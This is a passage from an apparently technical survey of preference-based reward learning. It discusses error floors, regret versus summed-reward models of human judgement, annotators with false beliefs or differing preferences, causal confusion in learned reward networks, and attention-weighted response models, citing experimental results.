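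The merging example has two hypotheses, $w_A$ (only speed matters) and $w_B$ (only clearance matters). Suppose $w_A$ is true, but the passenger mistakenly chooses the slower of two merges that have equal clearance and differ in speed by ten units. This choice has probability 0.000045 under $w_A$ and 0.5 under $w_B$, so it multiplies the odds of $w_B$ against $w_A$ by about 11,000. The learner would need eight correct answers to the usual $(2, -1)$ query to outweigh this mistake.

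The standard fix is an error floor, a minimum probability for every answer, which Christiano and colleagues set at 0.05. With that floor, the same mistaken answer multiplies the odds of $w_B$ by only 10, and three correct answers outweigh it.

The floor makes the posterior harder to compute. For a very surprising answer, the log-likelihood flattens out instead of continuing to fall, so it is no longer concave. The posterior can then have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that is not the MAP estimate. Christiano and colleagues did not report how their method performs without the floor, so their results do not show how much the floor helps with real people.

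A more realistic response model can also make learning worse. In simulations by Basu, letting people skip follow-up questions they were unsure about sped up learning, but adding this behaviour to the response model slowed it down. The simulations were repeated 100 times with a single reward function, so they show only that realism does not guarantee better estimates.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

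Contrastive preference learning assumes that people judge clips by regret, not by the sum of rewards. The main evidence for this assumption comes from Knox and colleagues. When the environment is deterministic, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \left[ R(\tau) + V^*(s_H) \right],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return obtainable from state $s$. A clip therefore has high regret if it leaves the car in a much worse position than it could have reached.

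They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the scrape has a reward of −5 and the crash −100. The first clip has a return of 0 and the second a return of −5, so the summed-reward model with $\beta = 1$ gives a 99 per cent chance that a person prefers the first. But the first clip has a regret of 100, and the second has none if the scrape was the best possible outcome. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

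The researchers taught participants the rules and payoffs of the delivery game. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid one or two dollars for most moves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After filtering, the data contained 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for a typical answer. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual answers with much confidence. Some of the loss was unavoidable because participants could also declare a tie.

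With only roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to improve the summed-reward model, and without that batch its policy did worse than moving at random.

Knox and colleagues also proved that if people judge by regret, unlimited answers covering every pair of clips determine which policies are optimal. The same number of answers based on summed reward may not be enough. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or win some amount. A person who judges summed reward without error ranks the win above the safe outcome and the loss below it, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is the better choice only if the win is worth 11. A person who judges by regret would prefer the gamble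 in that case, even when it loses, and would prefer the safe action if the win were worth 9.

### When the person is wrong about the environment

The regret model requires the person to know which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the real layout, and assumes that the person does too, will infer that something valuable is on the left.

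Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, scores a clip by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is the future reward that the person expects after the clip, correctly or not. The learner infers $r$ and $V$ together. It then discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and its own knowledge of the environment, so the person's mistake about the grid does not become part of the goal.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the right goals if a reward function can express the person's preferences about whole futures, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The model also works if people judge only summed reward. In simulations, the learner recovered the reward even when the simulated person held false beliefs. The learner must estimate a value for each state as well as the rewards, so it may need more answers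 than a model with fewer unknowns.

Many learning algorithms assume that people compare clips by their summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what follows if people judge regret instead. The fitted "reward" of an action is then its negative regret, which is zero for the best actions and below zero for all others. If the fit is exact, maximising this function still produces an optimal policy. But comparisons between equally long clips cannot rule out a fit that adds one unit to every step, and with that fit a car could collect more reward by circling forever than by arriving. The fitted scores, like a target policy, may also be wrong when conditions change, such as when the road is wet.

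### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers instead of the response model. In one experiment, they showed each clip's summed reward to 39 people, its regret to 43 others, and neither to a control group of 42. Seeing either number moved people's answers significantly closer to the model based on that number. Showing these numbers cannot work in practice, because computing either one requires the reward that the learner is trying to find.

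They then taught people to estimate one of the two quantities themselves, with ten people in each group. Answers again moved closer to the chosen model. The rewards learned from these answers were better after training in regret, but comparatively poor after training in summed reward. Answers can therefore follow the model more closely without giving the learner more information about the task.

The training did not always carry over to another task. Participants learned the method in the delivery game and then judged a space game with different rewards. Those trained in summed reward still followed it more closely than the control group, but those trained in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the regret group did report more difficulty concentrating. Rewording the question instead of training people had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

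### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

A learner can also infer the wrong reward when the answers are accurate and plentiful. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They gave the networks every input needed to compute the true reward, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

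| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which matches the true distance as long as the spoon stays in front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed distance becomes negative and the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further, so the robot moved it towards the back of the person's head. In all three tasks, the learned rewards scored failed policies above successful ones, which rules out poor reinforcement learning as the explanation.

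This is the same difficulty as with merges in which speed and closeness always vary together. Tien and colleagues fitted each network by maximum likelihood, so they had no posterior whose spread could reveal the ambiguity.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles in the reaching task, greatly improved the policies, but an engineer must first work out which inputs are irrelevant. The researchers also recommend more varied data and further queries during training. In the feeding task, a few comparisons with the spoon behind the head would distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers found that noisy answers and missing causal features can make the problem worse, so the departures from the model's assumptions described in this section can compound one another.

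### People who want different things

Suppose half of a car's passengers put a weight of 2 on speed and the other half a weight of −2. When shown two merges that differ by one unit of speed, the first group picks the faster one 88 per cent of the time and the second group 12 per cent. If the learner pools the answers, they split evenly and the estimated weight is zero. After 1,000 answers, the posterior standard deviation is only about 0.06, so the posterior is concentrated near zero even though every passenger cares about speed.

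A mixture model assumes several reward functions instead, with weights $w_k$ and population shares $\pi_k$:

$$P(y \mid Q) = \sum_k \pi_k P(y \mid Q, w_k).$$

This does not help if each person answers once and anonymously, because the learner has to know which answers came from the same person. In the example, the two-group mixture predicts an even split for every difference in speed, as a single indifferent population does. But when asked the same one-unit query twice, a passenger from either group gives the same answer both times 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an indifferent passenger.

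Mixtures also reverse the usual advice to prefer the posterior mean to the MAP estimate. Swapping the two groups' labels leaves the likelihood unchanged, so with a symmetric prior the posterior mean weight of each group is zero, which is the compromise the mixture was supposed to avoid. A MAP estimate corresponds to a single labelling, so it keeps the groups separate.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, PreferenceEKF and the four other methods all predicted crowd-sourced human answers poorly. A likely reason, which the paper suggests, is that the annotators had different preferences, but it did not test this by fitting each annotator separately. Careless answers or judgements based on regret could also have contributed. The paper proposes particle filters, which represent a posterior by many weighted samples and so can follow several peaks,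 but leaves them to future work.

A person's preferences can also change from moment to moment. Basu describes a passenger who first prefers to let another car merge, then gets frustrated with its driver and prefers to overtake. An ordinary learner treats the second answer as noise. Basu's method presents a series of linked comparisons and infers two reward functions and how the person moves between them.

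The method worked with simulated users. In a study with real people, participants gave high ratings to trajectories based on their two learned reward functions and lower ratings to altered versions. But the two functions did not differ significantly for individual participants, so the study did not show that anyone needed more than one. Participants' preferences differed widely on keeping to the centre of the lane and away from the edge of the road, but were very similar on speed and avoiding collisions.

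### Noise that depends on attention

A single reliability constant $\beta$ assumes that people attend equally to every feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace it with a separate value $\beta_l$ for each feature $l$, which can change from one query to the next:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l w_l \left[\Phi_l(\tau_1) - \Phi_l(\tau_2)\right]\right)}.$$

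For example, a passenger with weights $(1, 3)$ on speed and clearance should usually reject the faster merge in the $(2, -1)$ query. If they consider only speed, they will pick it 88 per cent of the time. An ordinary learner would treat that choice as evidence that they care little about clearance. If the learner sets $\beta_l$ to zero for clearance, the choice affects only its estimate of the speed weight.

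The robot tells the person which features to focus on and assumes that they comply, rather than measuring their attention. If it gives no instruction, it assumes equal attention to all features. It decides what to ask about by first checking the person's demonstrations for features that they taught poorly. Its prior keeps the estimates for well-taught features, resets those for poorly taught ones, and puts the weights of irrelevant ones near zero.

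In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, this prior alone improved the average reward score over standard active learning by 13.0 per cent after five queries and 11.3 per cent after ten. The instructions were less reliable. When the demonstrations had taught one feature poorly, the benefit of the instructions peaked after a few queries and then declined. Adding correct instructions to the standard method eventually made it worse in all four settings. Answers about one feature in isolation cannot show how much that feature matters relative to the others.

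Merker and colleagues then tested 12 people on a simulated arm carrying coffee. After ten queries per task, the prior and the instructions each improved the learned reward significantly, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier with instructions. The instructions may have helped real people more than simulated users because the simulated users attended to every feature when they received no instructions.

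The study's conditions favoured the method because participants received a list of four objectives to pursue and the robot knew exactly which features the demonstrations had taught poorly. Even so, one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. The researchers suggest directing people's attention to more features as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.
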